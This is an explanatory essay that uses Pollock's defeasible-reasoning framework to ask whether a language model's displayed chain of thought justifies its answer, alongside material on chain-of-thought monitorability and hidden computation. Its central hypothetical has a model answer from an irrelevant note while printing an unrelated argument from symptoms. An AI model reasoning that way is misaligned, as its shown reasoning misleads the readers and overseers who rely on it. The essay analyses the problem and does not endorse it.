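# Whether displayed reasoning can justify a conclusion reached by other means

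## The question, and what a chain of thought shows

Displayed reasoning is an argument that a person or a machine shows to a reader in support of a conclusion. The argument often describes how its author reached the conclusion, as readers tend to assume, but it doesn't have to. A judge can decide a case on instinct and write the opinion afterwards, and a language model can print several paragraphs of reasoning that had no effect on its answer. What such an argument can justify, and for whom, is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Most of the tools for answering it come from John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who spent decades studying reasoning that falls short of proof.

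A made-up medical case makes the question concrete. A language model receives the following about a patient:

- the patient's symptoms
- the name of a drug the patient takes, which can cause the same symptoms
- a colleague's note that names disease B
- a line in the chart which shows that the note concerns another patient

The model answers "B" because of the note, but the argument it displays goes from the symptoms to B. These facts are stipulated. With a real system, nobody could tell what caused the answer from the text alone. The case leaves open whether the patient has B.

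"Does the reasoning justify the answer?" runs three questions together:

1. Does the argument support the answer?
2. Is the system justified in giving the answer?
3. Is a reader justified in believing the answer?

How well the argument supports the answer depends on the symptoms and on medicine, and would be the same if the words had come from a textbook. The system's justification depends on what it did with all the information it had, including the drug and the chart line. A reader's justification depends on what that reader knows, so a doctor with the chart open and the patient's brother with only a printout can read the same paragraph without being equally justified in accepting its conclusion.

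So answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others. Suppose a specialist allows for the drug and B is still the best explanation of the symptoms. The specialist can then repair the argument and reasonably believe B, even though the system named B because of somebody else's note. A system could also compare B carefully with a drug reaction, settle on B for good reasons, and then print a muddled paragraph that doesn't support B.

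"Justified" here means having good enough reason to think the answer true, which is different from having good reason to say it. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, illustrates the difference with a medical example in which the evidence supports two diseases equally. An agent that picks one at random and treats it may do serious harm, when leaving the patient alone might have done none. Pollock advises the agent to record the tie, believe neither diagnosis, and only then decide what to do. Picking at random is fine when the choice is between two equally good picnic sites. A model told to name exactly one disease might have a practical reason to print "B" without having adequate reason to think it correct.

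### How a reasoning model writes

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard design, outputs one token, takes the whole sequence so far back in as input, and outputs the next (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). Each round is a forward pass, in which numbers travel up through a fixed stack of layers. According to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a lay explanation from Astral Codex Ten, current frontier models probably have around 100 layers.

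A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. People first got such text by prompting for it, and developers now train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* how this training affects the text. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to reward, and the reward normally depends on the final answer. Nobody grades the chain of thought directly, so training shapes it mainly through its contribution to answers that score well. This pushes the text to be useful, but useful text need not be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

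The text can affect the answer because, once written, it becomes input. If a model works out a subtotal and writes it down, every later pass can build on it. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem. Writing matters more for a transformer than the comparison suggests, because within a pass information only moves up through the layers. A result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues conclude that when a task has enough steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to use the chain of thought as working memory.

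How much fits into a single pass, unwritten? Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a measure they call opaque serial depth. Rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest run of operations between one readable token and the next in which each has to wait for the one before. Since different circuits can compute the same function, the definition takes the circuit that makes this longest run as short as possible:

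depth = the minimum, over circuits C of permitted size, of the length of the longest path in C

The permitted size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, because without some limit a giant lookup table would make almost any function look shallow. Finding the true minimum is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the maximum length the bound is 11,662, so even a very long text adds only 340 operations to the longest sequence inside one pass. An operation such as a multiplication is much smaller than an inference, so the bound doesn't imply eleven thousand hidden steps of argument, but it does leave room for a good deal of processing that no reader sees.

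This is also why the answer can depend on something the chain of thought never mentions. Every pass takes in the prompt as well as the text written since, so when the model produces the token "B", its input includes both the colleague's note and the displayed argument about symptoms. The architecture doesn't require the note to affect the answer through the written steps, or to affect those steps at all. Picking a disease name out of a note is also presumably easy enough that a model doesn't need working memory to do it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that on hard tasks some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not. On easy tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but only because it tends to.

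Models may be becoming able to do more computation without writing it down. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (September 2026), a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model also makes it reveal less of its "thinking". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes the change as letting models compute for longer before each token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes the response of OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Both accounts can be true, since depth could have increased and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

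Depth would increase much more in designs that feed the network's internal numbers back in as input without turning them into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length in an ordinary transformer, but in proportion to the length in a network with recurrent blocks, which pass internal state from each token to the next. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in openly available models has risen slowly in recent years, and expect that to continue unless developers adopt such designs.

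### What the reader gets to see

Often the reader doesn't see the chain of thought at all. OpenAI says in *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, that it does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of its hosted models. Developers get a summary only if they request one. In one sample response in the guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but sees only as a count. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries. By contrast, anyone can download and run OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains which output channel carries the raw text.

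The guide's sample summary covers reasoning about what the capital of France is. It describes Paris as a well-known fact, but most of it is about tone: whether to add a hint of the city's charm, and how to avoid fluff. The answer that follows is a single plain sentence. The summary may be a perfectly fair record of planning, but it contains almost nothing that counts as a reason to believe that Paris is the capital.

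So the argument in the medical case could be any of several kinds of text. If it is the raw chain of thought, it came before the answer and could have influenced it. If it is a summary, it may leave out things that were in the chain of thought. If it is an explanation printed after the word "B", it cannot have helped to produce that word, however good the argument is.

### Arguments and reasons

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock describes the customary picture of an argument as a sequence of propositions, each of which is either a premise the argument starts from or an inference from earlier propositions in the sequence. He prefers to draw arguments as graphs, because the order in which someone writes down two unrelated sub-arguments does not affect how either works. A reason licenses a single step and can be written as a pair ⟨Γ, p⟩, where Γ is the set of premises and p is the conclusion.

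Conclusive reasons logically entail their conclusions, so nobody can rationally accept the premises and deny what follows. Most of the reasons people use are weaker. They are defeasible, which means they support a conclusion but can lose their force when more comes to light. If a wall looks grey, that is a good reason to think it is grey, until it turns out that the wall is white and badly lit. Pollock's test for defeasibility is whether new information can oblige someone to give up the conclusion while keeping every premise. For example, a black swan refutes "all swans are white" without casting doubt on the white swans already observed. Philosophers long held that good reasoning had to be deductively valid, but Pollock regards that tradition as thoroughly discredited, since perception, induction and everyday prediction all fail its standard.

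The argument from the symptoms to B is defeasible. It probably has the form Pollock calls the statistical syllogism: this patient has these symptoms, most patients with these symptoms have B, so this patient has B. Learning about the drug may remove the justification for concluding B, even though it gives no reason to doubt that the patient has the symptoms. Displayed arguments also tend to leave parts out. "She has these symptoms, so it's B" omits the premise about how often the two go together, and a reader who wants to know whether the argument supports the answer has to supply that premise and check it.

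Pollock distinguishes constructing an argument from accepting its conclusion. A reasoner can construct arguments for and against a claim before believing either conclusion. This distinction is useful for machines because we can ask what arguments a system has constructed, and how they bear on each other, without first settling whether the system believes anything. Pollock had machines in mind himself. His 1994 paper gives rules for computing what is justified, and reports that he had implemented them in OSCAR, an automated reasoner.

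### Reasoning after the fact

Reasoning is post-hoc when it comes after the conclusion is settled. A chain of thought always appears before the final answer, but that order doesn't determine whether it is post-hoc, because the forward passes that write it may already favor one answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites work in which researchers could sometimes decode the answer before the reasoning began.

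Post-hoc reasoning is not wrong in itself. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say that it is often permissible to start from a belief and then look for grounds for it. On their account, this becomes rationalisation when a distorting factor steers the search for arguments. Such a factor is not good evidence for the conclusion, and the arguments never mention it. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill, and she wants to keep it. She tells herself that a man who can't count shouldn't sell newspapers, that last week's paper was wet, and that everybody does it. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

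Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two diagnostic tests, though they don't treat them as a definition. Would Dana have stayed about as confident if these justifications had not been available? Would she have found them sufficient if she hadn't wanted the money? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest rationalisation.

In the medical case the note plays the part of the $20. It concerns another patient, so it is no evidence about this one, and it fixed the answer without appearing in the argument. The model would have answered "B" with or without the argument from symptoms, which settles the first test. The second is harder. With the note deleted from the prompt, the model might have blamed the drug, or might have found the symptoms quite enough for B, and nothing in the case says which. Nor would the result show whether the argument is any good. Schwitzgebel and Ellis grant that even an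 inveterate rationaliser will sometimes land on powerful reasons. "Rationalisation" describes how an argument came to be offered, and a reader still has to look at the argument. (Had the note been about the right patient, an argument from the symptoms written afterwards would have been post-hoc without being a rationalisation, because a colleague's diagnosis of this patient is a good reason to favour B.)

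Schwitzgebel and Ellis also require some minimal sincerity, so a deliberate lie is not a rationalisation in their sense. It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a language model. The other parts of the definition are enough for judging displayed reasoning. They require that something other than a good reason steered the argument, and that the argument is still offered as the ground for the answer.

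### Two senses of "warrant"

Epistemologists use "warrant" in two quite different senses. The relevant one here is Pollock's "justification in the limit," which means roughly what would still be justified once all possible relevant reasoning had been done.

The better-known sense of "warrant" is Alvin Plantinga's. Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, define warrant as whatever makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. An incurable optimist who ignores the forecast, expects sunshine and happens to get it has a true belief without warrant. In Plantinga's theory, which he restates in *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, warrant depends on where the belief came from. The belief must come from faculties that are working properly, in an environment that suits them, according to a design that aims successfully at true belief.

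The two senses of warrant would lead to different verdicts in the medical case. If we extended Plantinga's account to cover a machine, the fact that the answer came from another patient's note would count heavily against its being warranted. Warrant in Pollock's sense depends only on whether B would stand after complete reasoning from the same information, including the chart line and the drug. B could therefore be warranted in this sense even though the system never did that reasoning.

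Plantinga uses "warrant" in a different sense from Pollock. *Pollockian Quasi-Internalism* examines what Plantinga calls Pollock's account of warrant, by which he means Pollock's account of knowledge. Its central notion is "objective justification", which a belief has, roughly, if it would remain justified for the same reason whatever further truths the believer learned. Someone who looks at a red ball, unaware that a red lamp is shining on it, may justifiably believe that the ball is red without knowing it, because learning about the lamp would undo the justification. Warrant in Pollock's own sense adds only further reasoning from what the person already has, which would not reveal the lamp.

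## Justification from the inferences actually drawn

Whether a conclusion is justified at a given moment, in Pollock's sense, depends on which arguments the reasoner has constructed by then and which of them defeat others. Pollock represents both in an inference graph. Each node is a step of reasoning, either something the reasoner starts from or something it has inferred. Inference links connect premises to what the reasoner infers from them, and defeat links connect a defeater to what it defeats. A conclusion supported by two arguments gets two nodes, so an objection can defeat one argument without defeating the other.

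The nodes a reasoner starts from are initial nodes. They count as undefeated even though the graph contains no arguments for them. Pollock thinks a person's initial nodes can only be perceptual input, in a broad sense that includes introspection. A language model never sees the patient, so the natural counterpart is the text it receives, perhaps together with whatever medical knowledge it has from training. The rules don't test initial nodes, so if the prompt lists the wrong symptoms, the graph won't show the error. Prakken and Horty point out in *An appreciation of John Pollock’s work on the computational study of argument* that Pollock left attacks on premises out of his system because he wanted to know what follows defeasibly from a consistent body of information.

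The two kinds of defeater attach to the graph in different places. Suppose something looks red, which is a defeasible reason to think that it is red. A rebutting defeater is any reason to think it isn't red, such as a friend's word that it is white. Suppose instead that the reasoner learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they aren't. This is a reason to stop treating the look as evidence, but not a reason to think the thing isn't red, because plenty of red things are under red lights too. Pollock writes such an undercutting defeater as P ⊗ Q, which abbreviates the denial of "P wouldn't be true unless Q were true", where P is "it looks red" and Q is "it is red".

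A rebutting defeater attacks a conclusion, so it counts against every defeasible inference to that conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks one particular inference. Neither kind can defeat a deductive step. Rebuttal works in both directions, at least between equally good reasons, so if the friend's word counts against the look, the look also counts against the friend's word. Undercutting works in only one direction, since the thing's looking red is no evidence that the lights are off.

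### Which conclusions stand

Given a graph, which conclusions should the reasoner believe? Pollock starts with four principles that look hard to deny:

1. A conclusion is undefeated exactly when it is an initial node or has at least one undefeated argument behind it.
2. An argument is undefeated exactly when all of its inferences are.
3. If some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of an argument's inferences, that argument is defeated.
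4. If no undefeated argument does so, it is undefeated.

He tests them on an example with three arguments. The swan argument goes from a number of observed white swans to the conclusion that all swans are white. The premises of Herbert's argument are that Herbert is an ornithologist, that ornithologists are reliable about birds, and that Herbert says not all swans are white. Its conclusion is that not all swans are white. The premises of Simon's argument are that Simon is reliable and that he says Herbert is incompetent. Its conclusion is an undercutting defeater, namely that Herbert's word does not, in this case, support what he claims about swans.

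Nothing in the graph attacks Simon's argument, so by principle 4 it is undefeated. It supports a defeater for the inference from Herbert's word, so by principle 3 Herbert's argument is defeated. Herbert's argument was the only one attacking the swan argument, so the swan argument has no undefeated attacker. By principle 4 it is undefeated, and by principle 1 "all swans are white" stands.

Simon has reinstated the swan argument by defeating its defeater, without offering any evidence about swans. If someone now showed that Simon bears a grudge against Herbert, the swan argument could be defeated again. To determine an argument's status, one must follow these chains to their end in the graph.

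### Two witnesses and the rain

Without Simon, the computation cannot start, because the swan argument and Herbert's argument rebut each other, and settling the status of either requires already having the status of the other. Pollock calls this collective defeat and gives a simpler case, set in a closed room without windows. Jones comes in and reports that it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and reports that it isn't. With nothing else to go on, a sensible person would believe neither, which means treating both arguments as defeated. But then neither argument has an undefeated attacker, so principle 4 implies that both are undefeated, and this contradiction shows that principle 4 is false.

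Pollock rejects picking a side at random in such a case, just as he rejects picking at random between the two equally well supported diseases. Some researchers in artificial intelligence were content with reasoners that do this.

His repair is to consider every consistent way of labelling the graph and see what they have in common. A partial status assignment σ labels some or all of the nodes "defeated" or "undefeated". It has to label a node undefeated if nothing attacks the node or anything the node depends on. For the rest it follows two rules:

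- σ(n) = undefeated if and only if σ makes every immediate premise of n undefeated and every defeater of n defeated.
- σ(n) = defeated if and only if σ makes some immediate premise of n defeated or some defeater of n undefeated.

A status assignment is a partial one that is maximal, meaning that nobody can label any further nodes without breaking a rule. A node is undefeated if every status assignment labels it undefeated, and otherwise it is defeated. The rain case has two status assignments:

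| Node | One assignment | The other assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones says it is raining | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
| Smith says it is not raining | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
| It is raining | undefeated | defeated | defeated |
| It is not raining | defeated | undefeated | defeated |

So the reasoner keeps the belief that the two men made their reports and withholds belief about the weather.

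Pollock calls a node defeated outright if no status assignment labels it undefeated, and provisionally defeated if some do and some don't. A node defeated outright can't defeat other nodes, but a provisionally defeated node still can. Suppose that rain would be a reason to think that today's match is off, and that the fixture list is an equally good reason to think it is on. The reasoner isn't justified in believing that it is raining, but the chance that Jones is right about the rain is enough to stop the reasoner from simply trusting the fixture list.

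The distinction is easy to lose. Koons (2025), in *John Pollock’s System*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists as a consequence of the rules that a node is undefeated when its premises are undefeated and its defeaters are defeated. Pollock's version requires the defeaters to be defeated *outright*. Without that word, "it is raining" and "it is not raining" would both come out undefeated, which is the problem the repair was meant to solve. (Koons also calls a node "warranted" if it survives every status assignment. Pollock's word for that is "undefeated", and he keeps "warranted" for what survives on the idealised graph.)

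Assignments can leave some nodes blank because some arguments defeat themselves. In Pollock's example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so presumably it does look pink, and so presumably it is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If we label "the elephant looks pink" undefeated, the rest of the argument is undefeated too, including the conclusion that undercuts Robert's testimony, so we have to label "the elephant looks pink" defeated. If we label it defeated, the undercutting conclusion is also defeated, which leaves nothing to defeat "the elephant looks pink", so we have to label it undefeated. No complete assignment satisfies the rules. The maximal assignment leaves these nodes blank, and a blank node is not undefeated in every assignment, so Robert's word doesn't justify the belief that the elephant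 looks pink.

Prakken and Horty report a proof that these rules are equivalent to what is now called preferred semantics, one of several standard ways of deciding which arguments to accept in Dung's abstract theory of argumentation. They also describe a flaw that led Pollock to revise the rules in 2009. In their example, Albert says that the suspect hit the victim, and Donald denies it. If Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, then under the rules we should believe neither Albert nor Donald about the blow. But if Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable and Carole calls Albert unreliable, we should believe Donald. It seems odd that the number of people in the ring should matter. Trevor Bench-Capon, whom Prakken and Horty cite as dissenting, thinks that it should, because he regards rings of odd length as paradoxes and rings of even length as only dilemmas. The medical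 case contains no such ring, so the 1994 rules are adequate for it.

A more worrying possibility is that collective defeat spreads to nearly everything. Colour vision is perhaps 99.9% reliable at best, so among 10,000 colour judgements, almost certainly at least one is false. If that made all 10,000 defeat one another, no colour judgement would ever be justified, and neither would any diagnosis from symptoms that usually but not always mean B. Pollock replies by contrasting the judgements with tickets in a fair lottery. The argument that ticket 1 will lose conflicts with the arguments about the other tickets, because if all the others lose, ticket 1 has to win. But 9,999 correct colour judgements give us no reason to suspect the last one. He concludes that we are justified in believing our colour judgements, but not in believing that any particular ticket will lose. The same applies to diagnoses,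 as long as one patient's having B doesn't make the next patient less likely to have it.

### Justified so far

On Pollock's definition, a conclusion is justified for a reasoner if and only if it is undefeated relative to the graph of all the reasoning the reasoner has done so far.

The reasoner must therefore have produced an argument for the conclusion, since otherwise the graph contains nothing to support it. But producing one isn't enough, because the reasoner may also have produced an argument that defeats it.

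Justifying a conclusion requires an actual argument even when the conclusion could not be false. Pollock (2010), in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. The probability calculus gives every necessary truth a probability of 1. If justification worked like probability, everybody would have been completely justified in believing the theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it, even without any argument for it. Pollock concludes that justification depends on the arguments a reasoner has constructed, and that a belief's content matters only through those arguments.

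An example that Pollock gives in symbols shows how strictly he means this. In words, it might go as follows. If it is raining, the match is off, and if it isn't, the stadium road is jammed. The reasoner infers from Jones's report that the match is off, and therefore that either the match is off or the road is jammed. The reasoner infers from Smith's report that the road is jammed, and therefore reaches the same either-or conclusion. Both status assignments label this conclusion undefeated, but each does so by way of a different argument. Neither argument is undefeated on both assignments, so the conclusion is defeated under Pollock's rules.

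That seems harsh, since it must be either raining or not, and the conclusion follows from the two conditionals in both cases, without relying on Jones or Smith. But the reasoner hasn't yet drawn this separate argument. With a moment's thought, the reasoner could add it to the graph, and the conclusion would then be justified.

Further thought can also take justification away. Pollock distinguishes two ways in which this sort of reasoning is defeasible. It is synchronically defeasible because new information can defeat an old conclusion, and diachronically defeasible because more reasoning from the same information can reveal a defeater the reasoner had not yet found. In the medical case, the drug and the chart line are in the prompt from the start, so the graphs differ only in how much the system has inferred from that information.

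### The medical case on three graphs

The displayed argument leaves unstated the premise that most patients with these symptoms have B. We assume that this premise is true and that the system has it. We also assume, for each graph, that the system has drawn only the inferences described.

The graph of the displayed argument alone has one inference, from the symptoms and the statistical premise to B. Nothing attacks it, so the only status assignment labels B undefeated. A system that had done only this reasoning would be justified in concluding B, even if its prompt named the drug. The patient's taking the drug is also an initial node, but the system has inferred nothing from it. It counts against the argument only once the system combines it with what the drug does.

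**The note alone.** The only inference here is from the colleague's note to B, presumably with the help of a premise about how often colleagues get diagnoses right. If the system never connected the chart line with the note, nothing attacks this inference either, and B is undefeated. So a system can be justified in concluding B from a note about another patient. We would judge a doctor the same way if the wrong note were in a file and nothing in the file revealed the mistake, although the system, unlike the doctor, had the chart line that revealed it. If the system also infers from the chart line that the note concerns another patient, this adds an undercutting defeater, and B is defeated outright.

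If the chart line explicitly states that the note belongs to someone else, the system may not need even that inference. According to Pollock's 2010 paper, when a reasoner adds an inference to the graph, it may also have to add a defeat link from something already in the graph. A premise that is already a complete defeater would therefore take effect as soon as the system drew the inference from the note. The amount of work the system has to do before B is defeated depends on how explicit the chart is.

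The argument from symptoms does not appear in the graph of the note alone, so it has no status there and cannot justify B for a system that never drew that inference.

**The displayed argument and the drug.** Now the system draws the inference from the symptoms to B, and also infers, without printing it, that the drug explains the symptoms. This undercuts the inference to B. It doesn't rebut B, because a patient whose symptoms come from a drug may have B as well. The defeater can be stated in terms of probability. Among patients with these symptoms in general, the proportion with B is some high number r. If the drug often causes the symptoms in patients without B, the proportion is lower among those who take it:

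prob(B given the symptoms) = r, but prob(B given the symptoms and the drug) < r

Pollock calls this a subproperty defeater, because knowledge about a narrower class blocks an inference from a wider one. Prakken and Horty illustrate this with a bird called Tweety. Most birds can fly, which is a reason to think that Tweety can, but learning that Tweety is a penguin and that most penguins can't fly blocks the inference.

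Nothing in the graph attacks the inference about the drug, so it is undefeated in every status assignment. It is a defeater for the inference from the symptoms to B, so that inference is defeated outright. No other argument supports B, so B is not justified.

| What the system has inferred | Status of the displayed argument | Is B justified for the system? |
|---|---|---|
| B from the symptoms | undefeated | yes |
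| B from the note | not in the graph | yes, until the system connects the chart line with the note |
| B from the symptoms, and that the drug explains them | defeated outright | no |

The printed paragraph is the same in all three cases. A reader who checks it and finds that the symptoms support B has computed the argument's status on a graph that contains nothing else. That would be enough for a deductive proof, since no further inference could break the link between its premises and its conclusion. But if the argument is defeasible, a node that the system left out of its display can defeat it. An omission can also make the argument for B look defeated when it isn't, as when the display includes the symptoms and the worry about the drug but leaves out an inference that answers the worry.

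The system can answer the worry in two ways. First, the chart may also record that the symptoms began a week before the first dose. If the system infers from this that the drug did not cause them, that inference defeats the defeater and reinstates the original argument for B, as Simon reinstated the swan argument. Second, most patients with these symptoms may have B even among those who take the drug, though the proportion is a little lower. The original argument then stays defeated, but the system can draw a new one from the narrower class, and by principle 1 a single undefeated argument is enough. A specialist who says "yes, I know about the drug, it's still B" could mean either.

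### When some reasons are better than others

Pollock admits that the rules work correctly only when reasons are equally strong, and in medicine they rarely are. In his 2010 paper, he returns to the weather with two forecasters. Jones, a professional, is right 90% of the time, and Smith, who goes by his bunion, is right 80% of the time. Jones predicts rain and Smith predicts none. We might still be weakly justified in expecting rain, though less so than if Smith had made no prediction. If Smith were right 89% of the time, we probably wouldn't be justified in expecting it at all. Pollock therefore came to think that a weaker argument can lower the justification of a stronger one without destroying it, whereas on his 1995 account a defeater weaker than its target had no effect.

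So if the inference about the drug is only weak, B may lose some of its justification and still have enough. Pollock holds that how much is enough depends on the context and not on logic alone. He changed his mind about the calculation more than once, and the verdict on the third graph is best read as holding when the inference about the drug is about as strong as the one it attacks.

Pollock's view of how arguments combine bears directly on long displays of reasoning. He holds that several arguments for a conclusion justify it only as much as the best of them does, though most people think two independent arguments justify it better than one. When Carlos and Susan separately report rain, we have better reason to believe it than we would from Carlos alone. Pollock explains this by a further argument, which is that we know from experience that a report is more likely to be true when two people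 make it independently. Experience can also make agreement a reason for doubt. Bill and Stew are each reliable alone, but together they like to fool people, so hearing the same surprising story from both of them is a reason to doubt it.

If Pollock is right, a chain of thought that contains five arguments for B justifies B no better than the strongest of them does, unless the system also has reason to think that arguments of these kinds are more reliable in combination. Rewording an argument certainly adds nothing, but his own medical example is a difficulty for the general claim. Herman has symptoms that suggest lactose intolerance, and two different tests for it come back positive. Nobody has measured how often people with both results have the condition. Most of us would still say that two positive tests are better evidence than one, and Pollock grants that his appeal to known joint probabilities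 can't explain why.

### An argument worked out afterwards

The definition refers to all reasoning done to date, including reasoning done after the conclusion was reached. The graph does not record which argument came first, and Pollock states that the order in which a reasoner produces its arguments cannot affect their defeat status.

Suppose that at ten o'clock the system answers "B" because of the note, having already inferred from the chart line that the note concerns somebody else. Its only argument for B is defeated, so B is not justified. A minute later it works through the symptoms, considers the drug, finds that the symptoms began before the first dose, and infers B from the symptoms. The graph now contains an undefeated argument for B, so B is justified for the system. On this definition, it makes no difference that the reasoning was post-hoc. Likewise, a judge who decides a case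 on instinct, and then actually works through the law while writing the opinion, can end up justified in a conclusion that began as a hunch.

The later reasoning does not mean the system was justified at ten o'clock, and anyone who acted on its answer then did so when the system had no good argument for it. The later reasoning can also undermine the answer. If the system discovers while writing that the drug accounts for everything, that inference goes into the graph too, whether or not the system displays it.

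This kind of justification requires the system to have worked through the argument, and printing an argument may not amount to that. According to Pollock, someone who constructs an argument at least entertains its conclusion and the steps along the way. A student who copies a proof from the board without following it has not drawn any of its inferences. The question hardly arises for Pollock's program OSCAR, because its inference graph is a data structure in which we can look up what it has inferred. A language model has no such record. If we count every inference it writes as one it has drawn, then printing the argument from symptoms is enough to put that argument in the graph. A stricter standard would require evidence about what the network was doing while it wrote.

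The graph can also contain something the text leaves out. Pollock (2010) argues that people don't work out by explicit reasoning which of their conclusions are defeated. A fast background process does it, and they are aware only of the result, much as they see objects without being aware of how vision picks them out. A reasoner can therefore drop or keep a conclusion without putting into words how its arguments bear on one another. A chain of thought that never weighs the drug against the symptoms is weak evidence that the system never did.

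### The advantage of not looking

The system that inferred B from the symptoms and stopped had the same prompt as the one that went on to think about the drug. If a definition counts only the inferences a reasoner has drawn, only the first system is justified in concluding B, even though the second did more reasoning. Under such a definition, a reasoner seems to benefit from not drawing inferences that count against its conclusion.

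Pollock has a reply to part of this. There is always more reasoning that could be done, and people and machines have to act in the meantime. He says that when OSCAR acts on a conclusion it would have withdrawn given more time to think, that doesn't show it was irrational, because any reasoner with limited time will make this kind of mistake. This seems right about a doctor in a busy emergency department who hasn't yet reached the list of drugs. It is much less convincing about a doctor who has read the list, has a favourite diagnosis, and deliberately avoids thinking about what the drugs do. Both doctors could have the same arguments for B and lack the same arguments against it, and the definition would then yield the same verdict for both.

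Pollock treats how a reasoner should construct arguments as a separate question, so his theory leaves room to criticise the second doctor. But that would be a criticism of how the doctor conducts inquiry, and B would remain justified for the doctor in the meantime. The same is true of Dana with her $20 bill. If she only looks for reasons to keep the money, her graph will contain few defeaters, and the definition takes no account of why. Warrant removes the advantage of not looking because it depends on the idealised graph, which includes the inferences a reasoner avoided.

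The definition also leaves open whether a reasoner holds a belief because of the good argument in its graph. At one minute past ten, the system has two arguments for B, a defeated one from the note and an undefeated one from the symptoms. The undefeated argument is enough to justify B. But the system may still be answering "B" because of the note, in which case it would give the same answer even if the argument from the symptoms were defeated.

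## Warrant: what an ideal reasoner would conclude

A system that infers B from the symptoms and never considers the drug stays justified because it stopped reasoning early. To define warrant, Pollock removes this dependence on where reasoning stops. He takes the reasoner's present initial nodes and considers the graph of all possible reasoning from them, including every defeater, every answer to a defeater, and so on. A proposition is warranted for the reasoner if and only if it is undefeated relative to this idealised graph, under the same rules for working out what is defeated.

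A proposition can be warranted for a reasoner who has not reached it, or even thought of it, because warrant, unlike justification, requires only a possible argument rather than an actual one. If the evidence for B is spread across a forty-page chart and the system has so far drawn inferences only from page one, B may already be warranted for the system.

### The medical case with all the reasoning done

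Given the medical background that the arguments need, the idealised graph combines every inference from the three earlier graphs. The drug undercuts the argument from the symptoms, and the chart line undercuts the argument from the note. Nothing in the prompt counters either defeater, so both arguments are defeated outright. If there is no third argument, B is unwarranted.

Whether there is a third argument depends on how common B is among patients who have the symptoms and also take the drug. In Pollock's *Epistemology* version of the statistical syllogism, any proportion above one half gives a defeasible reason, and a higher proportion gives a stronger one. Suppose that 90% of all patients with the symptoms have B. If 85% of those who also take the drug have it, the argument from the symptoms alone is defeated, because 85 is less than 90. But an ideal reasoner would draw a new argument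 from the symptoms and the drug together, and B would be warranted. If only 10% of those on the drug have B, the ideal reasoner would conclude that this patient doesn't have it. We assume from here on that the figure is about 50%, which gives no warrant for B and no reason against it.

If the chart also dates the symptoms to a week before the first dose, an ideal reasoner would use the dates to rule out the drug, and B is warranted. With these two versions of the chart, justification and warrant can combine in all four ways:

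| | Chart dates the symptoms before the first dose: B is warranted | Chart gives no dates: B is unwarranted |
|---|---|---|
| B is justified | The system infers B from the symptoms, considers the drug, and uses the dates to rule it out | The system infers B from the symptoms and stops |
| B is not justified | The system infers B from the symptoms, considers the drug, and stops before it uses the dates | The system infers B from the symptoms, considers the drug, and stops |

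The columns differ in what the prompt contains and the rows in what the system has done with it, but all four systems could print the same paragraph about symptoms. Both systems in the bottom row have done the same reasoning and neither is justified, although one needed only one more inference to reach a good answer to the worry about the drug. The lazy system in the top right cell is justified only because it never raised that worry. It would be justified with the dated chart too, for the same reason, even though the dates answer the worry.

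### New information and further thought

Justification is defeasible both synchronically, by new information, and diachronically, by further reasoning alone. Warrant is defeasible only synchronically, because the idealised graph already contains all the reasoning that could be done from the existing information. New information adds an initial node and so changes the graph. Suppose B is warranted at ten o'clock on the dated chart, and at eleven the laboratory sends a test result that rules B out. B is no longer warranted at eleven, but the ideal reasoner made no mistake in concluding it at ten.

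In the original case the chart line was in the prompt, so a system that relied on the colleague's note made an error of reasoning, even if it was justified at the time. If somebody had added the chart line a day later, the system would have lacked information, and until then the note could have made B warranted. Pollock expects any reasoner to make both sorts of mistake and thinks it unrealistic to hope that clever engineering will eliminate either. A longer chain of thought over the same prompt can help a language model only with errors of reasoning. Searching a database or asking the doctor a question adds premises, which may change what is warranted.

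### Why nobody can list the warranted conclusions

It is mathematically impossible for a defeasible reasoner to produce all the warranted conclusions and no others in any reasonably rich language. This would be a natural requirement, and programs that prove theorems meet the corresponding one for deductive logic. Pollock credits the observation of the impossibility to Raymond Reiter and David Israel, who both made it in 1980. In *The Theoretical Basis*, an overview of the theory in his book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), he calls their observation informal and says he gave a more formal proof in 1992.

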